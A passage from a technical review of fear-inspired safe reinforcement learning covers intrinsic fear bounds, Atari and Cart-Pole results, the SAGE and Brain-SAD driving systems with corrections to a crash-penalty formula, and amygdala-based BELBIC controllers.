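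$$\eta(\pi_F) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon.$$

The proof is short. If the agent follows π* in the task with fear, its penalty is at most λ on a fraction ε of its steps, so it scores at least η(π*) − λε. The policy π_F is the best one for that task, so its score there can't be lower. Since the fear penalty can only lower a score, π_F does at least as well in the original task. If an optimal policy never enters the danger zone, π_F is also optimal in the original task.

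Because the average reward lies between 0 and 1, the guarantee is trivial once λε reaches 1. The researchers used a fear factor λ of 40 for Adventure Seeker, so the guarantee is useful there only if the best policy spends less than one step in forty in the danger zone. It isn't clear that this condition holds, since the reward keeps rising up to the edge.

The ledge task violates this assumption, since about a quarter of the moves on the most rewarding route start at the ledge. The 2016 version mentions a similar exception, a pot of gold at the edge of a cliff, and sets such cases aside. Lipton and colleagues are thinking of tasks such as driving, where they doubt a good policy ever needs to come within a split second of killing someone.

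The second theorem allows for a fear model that has learned from a limited number of examples, N. It also allows the agent to learn with a discount factor γ_plan that is lower than the task's own discount factor γ, which shortens the agent's horizon and can make it less sensitive to errors in F. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss in return, compared with an agent that has a perfect fear model, is at most of the order of

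$$\lambda\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{N} + \frac{\gamma - \gamma_{\text{plan}}}{1-\gamma_{\text{plan}}}.$$

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how complex the available fear models can be. More data shrink the first term but not the second, which is 0.5 for any N if γ is 0.99 and γ_plan is 0.98. The loss therefore approaches zero with more data only if the two discount factors are equal. The appendix recommends equal factors when λ(VC + log(1/δ))/N is below 1, and suggests that a lower γ_plan may help otherwise.

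The constants are also large. The appendix bounds the fear model's average error by 3,200 times the data term. If the VC dimension were 100 and λ were 40, the designer would need about 13 million examples to guarantee that λ times this error is below 1. In Adventure Seeker, 14 falls with a fear radius of 5 yield only 70 danger states, so the theorem can't explain why the method worked there.

The appendix also assumes that the examples come from the states that the agent's policy visits. Because the policy changes after each update, the analysis includes a term for the shift in those states. The algorithm instead takes half its examples from the danger buffer, and both buffers contain states from throughout training.

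The two theorems show only that, under their assumptions, fear doesn't reduce the agent's reward by much. Neither bounds the number of catastrophes during or after training.

### Two toy tasks and three Atari games

Lipton and colleagues used small networks with one hidden layer of 128 units for Adventure Seeker and a pole-balancing task called Cart-Pole. They chose a fear radius of 5 for Adventure Seeker because an agent there can escape danger with a few steps' notice. They set the fear factor to 40, phased in over 1,000 steps. At full strength, the penalty for entering a state with a fear score of 0.1 was 4, at least as much as the agent could earn in four turns at the top of the hill. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs, while ordinary DQNs kept falling at a constant rate.

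In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and receives a reward of 1 for every step that it succeeds. A catastrophe occurs when the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. The researchers first tried a short fear radius. Some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a score above zero only for the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, the fear model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which suggests that a gradual warning helps more than a sudden one. With a radius of 20, intrinsic fear far outperformed the ordinary DQN.

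The fear radius therefore has to be longer than the time the agent needs to recover. If it is shorter, the agent can no longer avoid catastrophe once it reaches a danger state, and fear only signals the catastrophe a few steps early. If it is much longer, ordinary states count as dangerous too.

For the Atari games, the researchers counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. Intrinsic fear earned more reward than the DQN in all three games, but its effect on safety was less consistent:

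- In Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen, the reward was significantly higher but the rate of deaths was about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have accepted deaths in exchange for points. The ledge agent makes a similar trade when λ is below 3.41.
- In Asteroids, the player pilots a ship, shoots asteroids for points and loses a life by hitting one. The improvement was larger than in Seaquest.
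- In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. The DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly.

The impressive Freeway result probably came from fear giving the agent something to learn from at every collision, long before it first crossed the road. It has little to do with forgetting, because the DQN had never scored and so had no good policy to forget. The 2016 paper describes faster learning as a second purpose of the method, alongside preventing repeated catastrophes.

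On the toy tasks, the researchers also tried the simpler remedy of sampling catastrophic states more often from a DQN's replay buffer, so that it would keep training on them. This DQN did no better than the ordinary one, and they concluded that the danger zone itself seems necessary. Ferguson and Law tried a related idea with their simulated car, storing the starting position of each episode that ended in a negative reward and beginning some later episodes from there. They report that the car drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve.

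In these comparisons, intrinsic fear subtracts the full λ when an episode ends in a catastrophe, whereas the ordinary DQN loses only the rewards that would have followed. Testing a DQN with a fixed penalty of 40 for each fall in Adventure Seeker would have shown how much of the improvement came from the penalty alone, but Lipton and colleagues report no such test. The Pong experiments suggest that a penalty wouldn't have stopped the relapses, although both the game and the learning algorithm were different. Intrinsic fear may do something a penalty doesn't, because it keeps the memory of danger in a separate network with its own data, but the published experiments don't isolate that effect.

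### Later tests and extensions

Later researchers have tested catastrophe predictors more than intrinsic fear itself. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, asked whether an agent that has met a danger in training recognises it in a new setting. They used 5-by-5 grids with one goal and one square of lava. A standard DQN trained on 1,000 grids still stepped into lava on unseen ones. The researchers then trained a classifier on the stored actions and their outcomes, and used it to block actions it predicted would be catastrophic. Unlike intrinsic fear, the classifier did not change the learned values and was used only after training.

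The classifier reduced catastrophes on unseen grids, but with more than 100 training grids, the agent reached the goal less often than the standard DQN. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the classifier raised too many false alarms. That would be a milder form of the problem on the ledge, where a high fear score keeps the agent off a route that is usually safe.

They also studied a simplified version of CoinRun, a game in which the player jumps over lava to reach a coin. On the grids, a catastrophe follows one step after the mistake, but in CoinRun the player may land in the lava several steps after a bad jump and can do nothing about it in mid-air. Combining the choices of five separately trained agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun. Disagreement among the agents' value estimates did help predict a catastrophe, but prediction was much easier one step ahead than ten.

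This is a problem for intrinsic fear because Cart-Pole needed a long fear radius to give the agent time to recover, yet the CoinRun results suggest that longer warnings are less reliable. The loss of reliability probably depends on the task. In a simulated driving task, *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) reports a predictor whose catastrophe probabilities rose gradually as the car approached the edge of the road, much like the graded scores on the better Cart-Pole runs.

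*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) subtracts a fear signal scaled by a factor λ, as intrinsic fear does, but also requires average fear to stay within a tolerable range. Transitions that end in an unsafe state receive a large negative target, so that short-term reward can't outweigh a catastrophe. The paper also guarantees that repeated evaluation of a fixed policy converges to a single set of values if rewards and fear are bounded and the learner discounts the future. The undiscounted target of intrinsic fear lacks this guarantee.

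Intrinsic fear has no danger states to learn from until the first catastrophe, and one catastrophe may not be enough. A Cart-Pole agent that has only dropped the pole to the left has no examples of the pole falling to the right or of the cart leaving the screen. The 14 runs in Adventure Seeker are a large improvement on a DQN that never stops falling, but they would be too many for a robot that breaks on its first fall. For such a robot, the first examples have to come from a simulator or, as in the work of Saunders and colleagues, from a person who stops the agent just before a catastrophe. For Pong, that person watched for about four hours and labelled 120 attempted catastrophes.

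## Fear signals in driving and navigation

Intrinsic fear relies on labelled states from past catastrophes, but several newer systems for cars and small robots compute fear from a world model. This is a network that predicts the next state and the chance of a collision from the current state and a proposed action. An agent can look several steps ahead before it acts by feeding these predictions back into the network.

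*Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work on driving. Their system, FNI-RL, imitates the amygdala's defensive responses to threats. They report that it performed about as well as 30 certified human drivers across a range of safety-critical scenarios. Their university, NTU (2024), adds that it avoided collisions better than human drivers when another vehicle suddenly cut into its lane.

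### Predicted harm plus uncertainty

Fear in FNI-RL combines anticipated harm with uncertainty, according to NTU. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* gives an explicit formula for its own system, SAGE:

$$F = \beta\,\hat{c} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}$$

Here ĉ is the predicted probability that the action will cause a safety violation, and σ̂ is the world model's uncertainty, scaled to a similar range. The weight β lies between 0 and 1. The world model is a set of networks trained on the agent's stored transitions, and SAGE averages their predictions. SAGE can also run the model forward for a few steps and compute fear from the predicted states.

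Suppose β is 0.5. At a ledge that the agent has crossed many times, ĉ is 0.1 and σ̂ is close to zero, so fear is about 0.05. On an unfamiliar but safe path, ĉ might be 0 and σ̂ 0.5, so fear is 0.25, about five times as high as at the ledge. Unlike intrinsic fear, the uncertainty term can make an agent cautious before its first accident. But it makes the agent cautious about anything unfamiliar, without distinguishing dangerous places from safe ones.

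SAGE's σ̂ is also a doubtful measure of unfamiliarity. Each network predicts an average outcome and a standard deviation around it, and SAGE averages the standard deviations to get σ̂. Suppose five networks predict that a car will stop after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their predictions differ widely, which suggests that the situation is unfamiliar, yet σ̂ is only 0.1. The spread between the predictions would be a better measure, because σ̂ mostly reflects randomness learned from the training data, such as erratic traffic.

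The other term, ĉ, requires examples of harm. In SAGE's driving tasks, the cost is 1 for a violation such as a collision and 0 otherwise, so the world model has to be trained on violations before it can predict them. For a small wheeled robot, the cost instead rises from 0 when the nearest obstacle ahead is 1 metre away to 1 when it is half a metre away. The robot can therefore learn fear from near misses, but only because the designer has already defined being close to an obstacle as dangerous.

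*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted sum, but averages the collision risk and the uncertainty over several networks and several future steps. Rong, Yin and colleagues object that FNI-RL's fear depends only on the state, so it doesn't reflect what a particular action would lead to. Their own system still relies on past crashes. It labels each stored step by whether its episode ended in a collision. As they define it, the label would mark a step 20 seconds before a crash the same way as the last one, which makes the fear radius, in the terms of intrinsic fear, the whole episode.

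*“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combines fear with curiosity to guide a ground vehicle. The method draws on psychological evidence that the brain balances the two during exploration. Its model constrains the policy and rates stored experiences by threat and novelty. These ratings determine how often the agent learns from each experience, and they serve a similar purpose to the danger buffer in intrinsic fear.

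### A limit on average fear

In FNI-RL, as Rong and colleagues describe it, the main agent maximises reward while keeping cumulative fear below a limit, and scores actions by their value minus their fear. A second agent, the adversary, tries to maximise that fear. The system combines both agents' action distributions at each step, so the main agent practises under disturbances that increase its fear.

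SAGE has no adversary of this kind in its learning rule. It maximises discounted reward subject to a limit F₀ on average fear, and enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Each round of learning works as follows:

1. The world model computes the fear of the actions that the policy proposes.
2. The value networks learn from the target r + γ(Q − λF), where Q and F refer to the next state and action. If the transition is a safety violation, the episode ends and the target is −c*, a large negative number.
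3. The policy shifts towards actions with a high value of Q − λF.
4. The algorithm raises λ if average fear is above F₀, and lowers it if average fear is below F₀.

Unlike the fear factor in intrinsic fear, λ keeps adjusting throughout training. But F₀ is harder to interpret than an ordinary limit on harm, because fear combines collision risk with uncertainty. With β = 0.5, a collision risk of 0.32 with no uncertainty gives a fear of 0.16, and so does a risk of 0.02 with an uncertainty of 0.3. Setting F₀ to 0.16 therefore doesn't specify how many collisions are acceptable. The average in step 4 also only approximates fear under the current policy, because the agent reached some of the stored states under older policies.

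Brain-SAD limits a mixture of the fear score and the output of a cost critic, a form of safety critic. Its driving policy multiplies the probability of each candidate action by exp((Q − λΨ)/η), where Ψ is this mixture and η controls how strongly the policy may change. The policy network then learns to imitate the reweighted choices.

### How large must the crash penalty be?

The penalty c* in SAGE is meant to make every trajectory that ends in a violation worth less than any that stays safe. The derivation assumes that once the agent is on course for a violation, the violation happens within H steps. *Self-Aware Active Learning* takes this assumption from FNI-RL and from work by Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021). The bound H plays the same role as the longest time to failure in the theorem of Massiani and colleagues.

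Let reward lie between r_min and r_max, and fear between f_min and f_max. The best case for an unsafe trajectory is to collect r_max for H steps with minimal fear, and then pay a penalty c at every later step. The worst case for a safe trajectory is to collect r_min for ever with maximal fear. The paper requires

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - c\,\gamma^H}{1-\gamma} - \lambda f_{\min} \;<\; \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} - \lambda f_{\max},$$

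which rearranges to

$$c > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}+\lambda(1-\gamma)(f_{\max}-f_{\min})}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

The algebra is correct. The paper's final formula for c* assumes that fear varies by at most 1 and divides the right-hand side by 1 − γ:

$$c^* = \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H(1-\gamma)} + \frac{\lambda}{\gamma^H} - \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The division by 1 − γ makes sense, although the paper uses one symbol for both penalties. The derivation imposes c at every step after the violation, but the algorithm ends the episode and imposes c* only once. A single penalty of c/(1 − γ) equals the discounted sum of a penalty of c at every step forever.

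The error is in how the derivation counts fear. Both sides of the inequality subtract λ times fear only once, but the learning target subtracts it again at every step. Suppose that γ is 0.99, H is 10, λ is 1, and both reward and fear range from 0 to 1. The formula then gives a penalty of 11.7. The two extreme trajectories have these returns:

| Trajectory | Fear subtracted once, as in the derivation | Fear subtracted at every step, as in the algorithm |
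|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 and no fear for 10 steps, then a crash | −1 | −1 |
| Reward 0 and maximum fear for ever, no crash | −1 | −100 |

Even by the paper's own accounting, the two trajectories tie, although a slightly larger penalty would fix that. With the actual learning target, the crash comes out far ahead. If fear ranges from 0 to 1, the penalty would have to exceed

$$\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}+\lambda}{\gamma^H(1-\gamma)} - \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

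which is about 121 in this example, ten times the published value. It also has to grow whenever λ grows.

An agent with an accurate fear signal would never reach these extremes, because the signal would be high before a crash and low on a safe road. But uncertainty alone can keep fear high on a safe road that the agent doesn't know. With β = 0.5 and maximum uncertainty, the safe trajectory in the example would have a return of −50.

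The horizon assumption also limits what a corrected penalty could guarantee. An agent that earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps and then crashes has a return of almost 100, more than many safe trajectories, because discounting makes the crash penalty negligible. The penalty is guaranteed to rank safe trajectories above unsafe ones only once the agent must choose between a safe course and one that leads to a violation within H steps. That is enough for an optimal agent to choose the safe course if its actions have predictable results. But traffic is partly random, and when a merge ends in a collision once in a hundred attempts, the collision doesn't become certain until the last moment. The formula doesn't include this probability, although rarer accidents need larger penalties, as in the ledge example.

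The designer also has to know H. If violations could take 100 steps instead of 10, the published formula would give a penalty of 176 instead of 11.7.

### Handing over control

SAGE also hands control to an expert for a short time when fear exceeds a threshold. The expert may be a person, a rule-based controller or another trained policy. The threshold depends on curiosity, which SAGE defines as the gap between the state that the world model predicted and the state that followed. A larger gap lowers the threshold, so curiosity makes the agent more cautious and doesn't reward it for exploring. In an unfamiliar place, uncertainty may raise the fear score while curiosity lowers the threshold.

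The agent then learns to imitate the expert's actions, giving more weight to those to which its value networks assign higher values than its own. An action valued 1 higher than the agent's choice gets a weight of 2.7, and one valued 1 lower gets 0.37.

In Brain-SAD, fear chooses between two policies. The long-term policy handles ordinary traffic, and the short-term policy handles emergencies. The short-term policy first identifies other vehicles that are close and getting closer. For each one, it calculates how hard the car must brake:

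$$b = -\frac{v^2}{2(d - d_{\min})},$$

where v is the closing speed, d the distance and d_min the distance to keep. If a car is closing at 10 metres per second on another vehicle 25 metres away, and must keep 5 metres clear, it has to slow down by 2.5 metres per second every second. The policy must brake at least as hard as the most urgent of these values. Rong and colleagues call this limit a "dynamic fear boundary", but it doesn't use the fear score at all. It is the ordinary physics of stopping distances, and it depends only on the current state, as they say FNI-RL's fear does.

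### Collision and success rates

The most detailed driving results for SAGE come from 500 short scenes in Waymo's traffic recordings, 400 for training and 100 for testing. The researchers also made adversarial versions, in which surrounding vehicles behaved more dangerously, such as by cutting in. The table gives the results on the test scenes, averaged over five random seeds. SAC and TD3 are standard learning algorithms without a fear signal.

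| Method | Success, normal | Collisions, normal | Success, adversarial | Collisions, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0% | 21.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| TD3 | 73.4% | 20.6% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| FNI-RL | 83.8% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6% | 13.2% |

*Self-Aware Active Learning* reports the spread between seeds for speed and acceleration, but not for these rates. The differences in adversarial traffic are probably too large to be due to chance, but their cause is less clear. The task's reward deducts only 1 for a collision, as much as the car earns for one unit of forward progress, so little besides the loss of later rewards discouraged collisions when training SAC and TD3. FNI-RL was the only baseline with a constraint, and the researchers tested neither a well-chosen fixed penalty nor an ordinary constrained method such as PPO-Lagrangian.

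SAGE also had an expert, which in the Waymo scenes was a separate policy already trained by standard reinforcement learning. In another test, the car spent 1,000 episodes on one route and then 500 on a new one, where the new route's expert had already trained. At the switch, SAGE's success rate fell less than those of SAC and FNI-RL, and it recovered faster. The plotted collision rates for this training exclude collisions from the expert's own training, so some of the collisions that SAGE avoided may have occurred while the expert was learning.

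In a third simulation, run in CARLA, a parked truck hid a pedestrian. In this test the expert had learned from human drivers, and the only baseline was D3QN, a variant of the deep Q-network. D3QN kept colliding even after long training, while SAGE's driving became safer and smoother.

The field tests are the best indication of how much an expert contributes. A wheeled robot had to get past fixed or moving obstacles in four indoor scenarios, with 20 trials of each. SAGE succeeded in all 80 trials. HG-DAgger, which learns from expert corrections and has no fear signal, succeeded in 70, and another method with human guidance succeeded in 67. A conventional path planner succeeded in 58 and SAC in 47. Most of SAGE's advantage over SAC may therefore come from the expert, though SAGE also outperformed the other guided methods. A perfect score in 20 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of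 up to about 14% in that scenario.

Rong and colleagues tested Brain-SAD in SUMO, a traffic simulator, at intersections without traffic lights. They measured success rates during training, so unlike many safety results, theirs include collisions that happened during learning. Each rate is an average over three rounds of 150 episodes.

| Setting | Brain-SAD | FNI-RL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
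| Scene B, moderate traffic | 97.56% ± 0.38 | 96.67% ± 1.15 | 97.29% ± 0.13 |
| Scene C, heavy traffic | 97.11% ± 0.77 | 93.48% ± 1.72 | 96.67% ± 0.67 |
| Six intersections in a row | 94.00% ± 0.67 | 92.22% ± 0.38 | 88.89% ± 2.34 |

In Scene B, Brain-SAD beats the best other method by only about one episode in 450. Its lead over FNI-RL in Scene C is more convincing, with about 13 failures compared with FNI-RL's 29. The baselines included other brain-inspired agents and driving systems based on language models, but none of the multiplier-based or action-projection methods that Rong and colleagues criticise for their static constraints.

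Brain-SAD also drove close to other vehicles. In Scene B, its median time to collision (the time until it would hit another vehicle at current speeds) was 1.0 seconds, compared with 1.7 for the most cautious method. It crossed the intersection faster than any other method in both scenes, and Rong and colleagues describe its speed as somewhat aggressive but within acceptable limits.

### What the brain analogy adds

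FNI-RL can be described without reference to fear as a constrained learner with a predictive measure of risk and an adversary. Neither the constraint nor the adversary depends on an analogy with the amygdala. In the same year, He, Huang and Lv (2023) presented another robust driving method built on adversarial attacks and safety guarantees. He and colleagues nevertheless argue that FNI-RL's results show the importance of simulating the amygdala. Comparing FNI-RL with agents that lack such a component can show that the whole system works, but not that it works because it resembles the amygdala. For Feariosity, the analogy suggests pairing a risk estimate with a novelty estimate, and an engineer could describe the result as a policy constraint with prioritised replay.

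SAGE would become a constrained learner that asks for help when predicted risk or uncertainty is high. This design is well motivated because a fear signal can reserve the expert's time for the moments that matter most, whereas a fixed constraint doesn't indicate when the agent needs help. No reported version of SAGE leaves out fear, leaves out curiosity or uses takeovers at random times, so it's unknown how much each part contributes.

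In Brain-SAD, the analogy shapes more of the structure. Fear feeds two signals, which Rong and colleagues name after the brain chemicals norepinephrine, for nervousness, and serotonin, for calm:

$$n_t = \eta_n n_{t-1} + k_n F_t, \qquad s_t = \eta_s s_{t-1} + k_s (1 - F_t).$$

The long-term policy drives when calm outweighs nervousness, and the short-term policy drives otherwise. The system learns separate coefficients for the two signals, so nervousness can, for example, fade more slowly than calm. If the coefficients were the same and the signals counted equally, their difference would be a running total of 1 − 2F, and one smoothed fear score with a threshold could replace them. Using two signals is therefore a real design choice that came from the analogy, although Rong and colleagues don't test it against a single signal.

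They do test many other parts, and attribute the system's advantage over other brain-inspired agents to its following the whole path from perception to action. Their ablations, in which they remove one part at a time, give these success rates:

| Version | Scene A, light traffic | Scene B, moderate traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.67% ± 0.67 | 97.56% ± 0.38 |
| Both policies, chosen without looking ahead | 95.33% ± 1.15 | 96.00% ± 0.67 |
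| Long-term policy only | 97.78% ± 0.38 | 97.33% ± 1.15 |
| Long-term policy only, no fear cost | 96.67% ± 1.33 | 93.56% ± 0.77 |
| Short-term policy only | 95.33% ± 0.00 | 93.33% ± 0.00 |
| Short-term policy only, no braking limit | 93.11% ± 1.02 | 92.00% ± 0.67 |
| Short-term policy only, no limits on actions | 86.67% ± 0.00 | 82.00% ± 1.15 |

In Scene B, the full system was barely more successful than the long-term policy alone, but it finished in 22.3 seconds instead of 29.8, so having two policies mainly saved time. The strongest evidence for fear is the drop from 97.33% to 93.56% when the long-term policy lost its fear cost. But this change removed the ordinary cost critic along with the fear score, so it shows only that the policy needs some constraint on harm, not necessarily one that includes fear. Removing the fear score but keeping the critic would have isolated the effect of fear.

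The largest drop in the table came from removing a fixed range for steering and acceleration, which has even less to do with fear. In Scene B, removing the braking limit from the short-term policy lowered performance by 1.3 points, and then removing the fixed range lowered it by another 10. The range is the same in every situation, so it is the kind of static constraint that Brain-SAD was meant to improve on.

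## Emotional learning controllers

The driving systems use the term "amygdala" for a fear signal, while an older line of work uses it for a learning rule in which learned connections never weaken. Morén and Balkenius (2000), in *A computational model of emotional learning in the amygdala*, proposed the rule as a model of emotional conditioning in animals. In 2004, Lucas, Shahmirzadi and Sheikholeslami turned it into a controller called BELBIC (Brain Emotional Learning Based Intelligent Controller). In the basic model, the permanence of these connections falls far short of curing the forgetting that troubles deep Q-networks, and BELBIC usually learns from ordinary control errors rather than from danger.

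### A memory that only grows

The model has two learning parts. One represents the amygdala. The other represents the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to suppress responses that no longer fit the situation. Both parts receive the same stimuli and the same reinforcing signal, R, which engineers call the emotional signal. For each stimulus of strength S_i, the amygdala part has a weight v_i and the orbitofrontal part a weight w_i. The output is amygdala activity minus orbitofrontal inhibition:

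$$E = A - O, \qquad A = \sum_i S_i v_i, \qquad O = \sum_i S_i w_i.$$

Morén (2002), in *Emotion and Learning*, gives this rule for the amygdala weights:

$$\Delta v_i = \alpha\, S_i \max(0,\; R - A).$$

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If the stimulus isn't negative, no factor on the right-hand side can be negative, so the weight can rise or stay the same but never fall. The orbitofrontal weights can move in both directions:

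$$\Delta w_i = \beta\, S_i R_o, \qquad R_o = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; A - R) - O & \text{if } R \neq 0,\\ \max(0,\; A - O) & \text{if } R = 0. \end{cases}$$

Without the emotional signal, inhibition grows until it cancels the amygdala's response. When the signal is present, inhibition moves towards the amygdala's excess response, which is often zero.

Morén based the one-way rule on studies suggesting that conditioning in the amygdala is permanent or very hard to reverse. He argues that retesting a learned reaction, especially a negative one, is so risky that an animal does better to assume it still holds.

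Suppose there is one stimulus of strength 1, both learning rates are 0.5, and the emotional signal is 1 for three trials, 0 for the next three, and then 1 again.

| Trial | Emotional signal | Amygdala weight | Orbitofrontal weight | Output after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.656 | 0.219 |
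| 6 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.383 | 0.555 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.191 | 0.777 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.984 | 0.096 | 0.889 |

The response almost disappears by trial 6, although the amygdala weight is as high as it was after trial 3. When the signal returns, the inhibition fades and uncovers the old association.

Animals usually relearn a lost association faster than they first learned it, and Morén's simulation reproduces this effect. In the table, however, relearning is hardly faster. The gap between output and signal halves on every trial from 1 to 3 and again from 7 to 9, and relearning has a small head start only because unlearning was incomplete. Morén used learning rates of 0.2 for the amygdala and 0.4 for the orbitofrontal part, so inhibition faded at twice the rate at which the amygdala had learned. This difference is the main reason relearning was faster in his simulation,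 so permanence alone doesn't produce the effect.

### What permanence does at the ledge

In this example, the ledge is a stimulus of strength 1, a fall produces a signal of 1, a safe crossing produces 0, and the agent survives its falls. Once the amygdala weight has reached 1, each safe crossing multiplies the output by 1 − β, and each fall moves it a fraction β of the way towards 1. The output is then an ordinary running average of the falls, which would fluctuate around the true risk of 0.1. A one-line learning rule with no amygdala would give the same numbers. At β = 0.5, a fall raises an output near zero to 0.5, and five safe crossings bring it back to 0.016. The agent still has its memory of the danger, but the memory no longer affects its behaviour. The model therefore offers less protection than a Pavlovian fear memory that rewards cannot erase.

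The permanent weight could matter more in Morén's extended version of the model, which gives the orbitofrontal part information about context. An agent that had learned to suppress its fear on a dry ledge might then become afraid again on a wet one, because only the inhibition would be specific to the dry context.

The amygdala rule can also prevent an agent from learning about a danger. All stimuli share the same gap, R − A, so if one stimulus already predicts the signal, the gap is zero and a second stimulus gains no weight. Psychologists call this blocking, and Morén's simulations reproduce it. If fog already has a weight of 1 and the agent then falls from a ledge in fog, the ledge's weight stays at zero, and the agent would approach the same ledge without fear on a clear day.

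### From the model to a controller

A controller makes a machine, which engineers call the plant, follow a target such as a set depth or speed. *Computational Modeling of the Brain Limbic System* (Shahmirzadi, 2005) describes how to use the emotional model as a controller. The sensory input represents the plant's current situation, the emotional signal indicates how well the controller is performing, and the output E becomes the control action. Another node, named after the thalamus, sends the strongest sensory input directly to the amygdala part as a quick but coarse signal.

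Shahmirzadi keeps the amygdala rule but uses a simpler orbitofrontal one:

$$\Delta w_i = \beta\, S_i\,(E - R).$$

Inhibition now grows when the output is above the emotional signal and shrinks when the output is below it. Early in learning the output is too low, so the orbitofrontal weight becomes negative and adds to the response. If both weights update together, the first three outputs in the example become 1, 1.25 and 1.25 instead of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the controller responds faster but overshoots.

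The designer has to choose the signals. Shahmirzadi notes that there is no unique way to do this and suggests

$$S = K_1 y + K_2 \dot{y}, \qquad R = K_3 e + K_4 u,$$

where y is the plant's output, ẏ its rate of change, e the tracking error (the difference between target and output) and u the control action. The sensory input makes the controller responsive to changes in the plant. The emotional signal combines tracking error and control effort because engineers generally want both to be small. The four gains, K₁ to K₄, are also for the designer to set.

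Once learning has settled, the model's output equals the emotional signal. Since that output is also the control action, u = K₃e + K₄u, and therefore

$$u = \frac{K_3}{1 - K_4}\, e.$$

With K₃ = 3 and K₄ = 0.5, for example, the controller multiplies the error by 6, so it has become a proportional controller. Shahmirzadi leaves out the max function to derive this result, and describes the full controller as a nonlinear, adaptive version of a controller that responds to the error and its rate of change. Any advantage BELBIC has over a fixed controller must therefore come from how it adapts over time.

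With these choices of signal, the amygdala weights can also lose what they have learned, because their permanence depends on stimuli never being negative. A plant's output can easily be negative, for instance when a robot arm swings to the left of its zero position. Suppose the amygdala weight is 0.875, the sensory input is −1 and the emotional signal is 1. Amygdala activity is then −0.875, which is 1.875 below the emotional signal, so the weight changes by 0.5 × (−1) × 1.875 ≈ −0.94. This single update lowers the weight to about −0.06, erasing everything it had learned.

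Negative emotional signals cause a different problem. Shahmirzadi suggests that they might represent fear or stress, and tests what happens when the signal switches from 1 to −1. The amygdala weight does not change, and the orbitofrontal part alone produces the negative output. If a designer represents danger by a negative number, as penalties do, the controller stores the response to danger in the orbitofrontal part, which can unlearn it, and the amygdala part permanently stores only responses to positive signals.

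### Submarines, trucks and turbines

Shahmirzadi compared the controller with a PID controller, the standard industrial design, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. In one simulation, each controller had to bring a submarine to a set depth. He then repeated the test with altered submarine parameters and with a disturbance.

| Condition | Overshoot, emotional / PID | Settling time, emotional / PID | Final error, emotional / PID |
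|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | 5.15% / 9.50% | 0.40 / 1.8 | 0.00% / 0.08% |
| Altered plant | 5.15% / 11.26% | 0.93 / 4.10 | −1.65% / −6.63% |
| Disturbance | 9.27% / 15.66% | 0.51 / 1.68 | 1.92% / 9.95% |

The emotional controller did better on every measure, but Shahmirzadi concedes that his PID comparisons are "not very fair", because his controller adapts and these PID controllers did not. The baseline may also have been badly tuned, since its final error was almost 10% and the accumulated-error term of a PID controller normally removes a constant error eventually.

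A harder test used a detailed model of a truck with a semitrailer, which can roll over. The baseline was sliding mode control, a nonlinear method that switches its action sharply to keep a system on a chosen course. The emotional signal combined errors in speed and yaw rate (how fast the truck turns). With the emotional controller, the truck leaned less when braking but more when accelerating, and its roll varied over a wider range when cornering. Its motion was generally smoother, and in cornering the controller used braking torques of about 10,000 newton metres, compared with 100,000 for sliding mode control. Shahmirzadi claims only a partial improvement, which is consistent with these mixed results.

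He also used the model to combine readings from four sensors that measured the outlet temperature of a gas turbine. The emotional signal here was based on comparing the combined reading with the sensors' readings. When two of the readings arrived 0.1 and 0.5 seconds late, a control loop that averaged all four became unstable, while one that combined them with the emotional model remained stable. With three readings delayed by 0.1 seconds, the averaging loop diverged, but the loop with the emotional model still reached its target of 400°C.

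Other engineers have moved from simulation to hardware. *A Fast Model Free Intelligent Controller Based on Fused Emotions* reports that a combination of BELBICs controlled a laboratory overhead crane in real time and performed well, with no prior model of the crane. *Brain-Inspired Modelling and Decision-making for Human-Like Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2022) uses a related circuit for tracking control in automated driving.

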